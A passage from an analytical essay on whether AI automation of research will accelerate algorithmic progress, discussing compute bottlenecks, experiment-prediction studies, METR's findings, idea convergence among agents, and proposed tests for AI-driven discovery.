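AI researchers might get round the bottleneck by finding methods that scale so well that even a modest training run gains a lot, or by finding many small improvements that work at any scale. They might also build better data and practice environments. If data explains most past efficiency gains, as Millidge argues, research labour could replace a lot of training compute, and refinement would benefit more than invention. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, thinks it is probably hard to find many large gains at fixed compute, since people would otherwise have found them already. He still puts about a 15% chance on software improving by five orders of magnitude in one year once AI automates the research.

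Better judgement could also replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a simple guess and the error that noise makes unavoidable, and they would close 90% of it by October 2030 if the trend continued. A company that could predict large runs this well would need fewer of them. However, the experiments were small and similar to the earlier ones, so the result may not carry over to forecasts across several orders of magnitude of compute.

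Compute will probably keep growing until 2030, so a fixed stock of chips is an extreme case. Larger runs would also make it easier to notice ideas whose benefits depend on scale.

METR's investigation offers some direct evidence against a severe bottleneck, since Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. Infobae reports that METR also saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but that it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and isn't confident.

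Automating most AI research may not be enough to make algorithmic progress self-sustaining. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their results with the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If AI directs every experiment and human researchers cost nothing, progress can sustain itself under most of that model's assumptions about the value of better researchers. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, progress can sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The few tasks that still need people could hold back all the rest, and choosing what to work on is likely to be one of them.

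### Office work and crowded fields

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that research is speeding up as much as the best-known charts imply. He cites OpenAI, where the length of tasks that AI completed internally grew slowly between June and October 2026. If he is right, forecasts that turn benchmark scores into research speed will overestimate the pace of both engineering and new ideas.

His argument poses a problem for TasteVal, whose clean tasks are more like a benchmark than office work. It is less of a problem for METR's finding at Anthropic, since a company's models can improve faster even if its agents still fail at long tasks, as long as they help people with short ones. But METR's measure has a related weakness, because it relies on tasks that are easy to check. Four months at one company is also a short period for establishing a trend.

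A breakthrough may make the next paradigm harder to find. An October 2026 study of 7.2 million papers found that breakthroughs narrow the range of later ideas. Something similar seems to have happened after o1, when the leading developers all turned to reinforcement learning within months. Converging like this may be reasonable, since a new method deserves a lot of refinement, but it leaves fewer people working on whatever comes next.

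AI could make the crowding worse. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, and copies of the same model will tend to favour the same ideas, many of them the popular ones in their training data. But a manager can tell an agent to spend a month on an unfashionable idea without damaging anyone's career. OpenAI pushed its groups of agents towards different approaches to the Navier–Stokes problem, and a company could do the same with learning methods. Whether it does so depends partly on how much compute it is willing to take from the method that currently makes money.

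### Signs that AI is speeding up discovery

Most of the numbers that companies publish would rise whether AI-run research favoured engineering or new ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that include the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. This share would be a good indicator of automation, but it would rise just as much if AI only tuned old methods.

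A company could get better evidence by recording, for every new method in its next large training run, whether a person or a model first proposed it and how its gain changed between small and large tests. If models proposed most of the minor adjustments but none of the methods whose gain grows with scale, they would be speeding up engineering. A single AI-proposed method that gave a threefold gain at 10²⁴ FLOP would be stronger evidence of discovery than another rise in the share of code that Claude writes.

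Companies could also run a blind trial in which people and models each submit ten proposals for a new learning method, with no problem set in advance, and a panel chooses which to test at scale without knowing who wrote them. Even a few dozen proposals would be expensive to test properly, so the first results might reflect the panel's taste more than that of the people and models who wrote the proposals.

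The speedrun is the best public place to look for AI agents producing new ideas that are hard to find. A contribution like Muon, which other developers then adopted in their largest models, would show that an agent had found one. TasteVal could test for the same ability by giving people and models much more time and checking whether either group began to produce Invented submissions.

Another test would be to train a model only on text from before 2017, give it the recurrent networks of the time and a reasonable amount of compute, and see whether it dropped the recurrence and relied on attention. Researchers would have to keep every later paper out of the training data, and there may be too little text from before 2017 to train a model as capable as today's.
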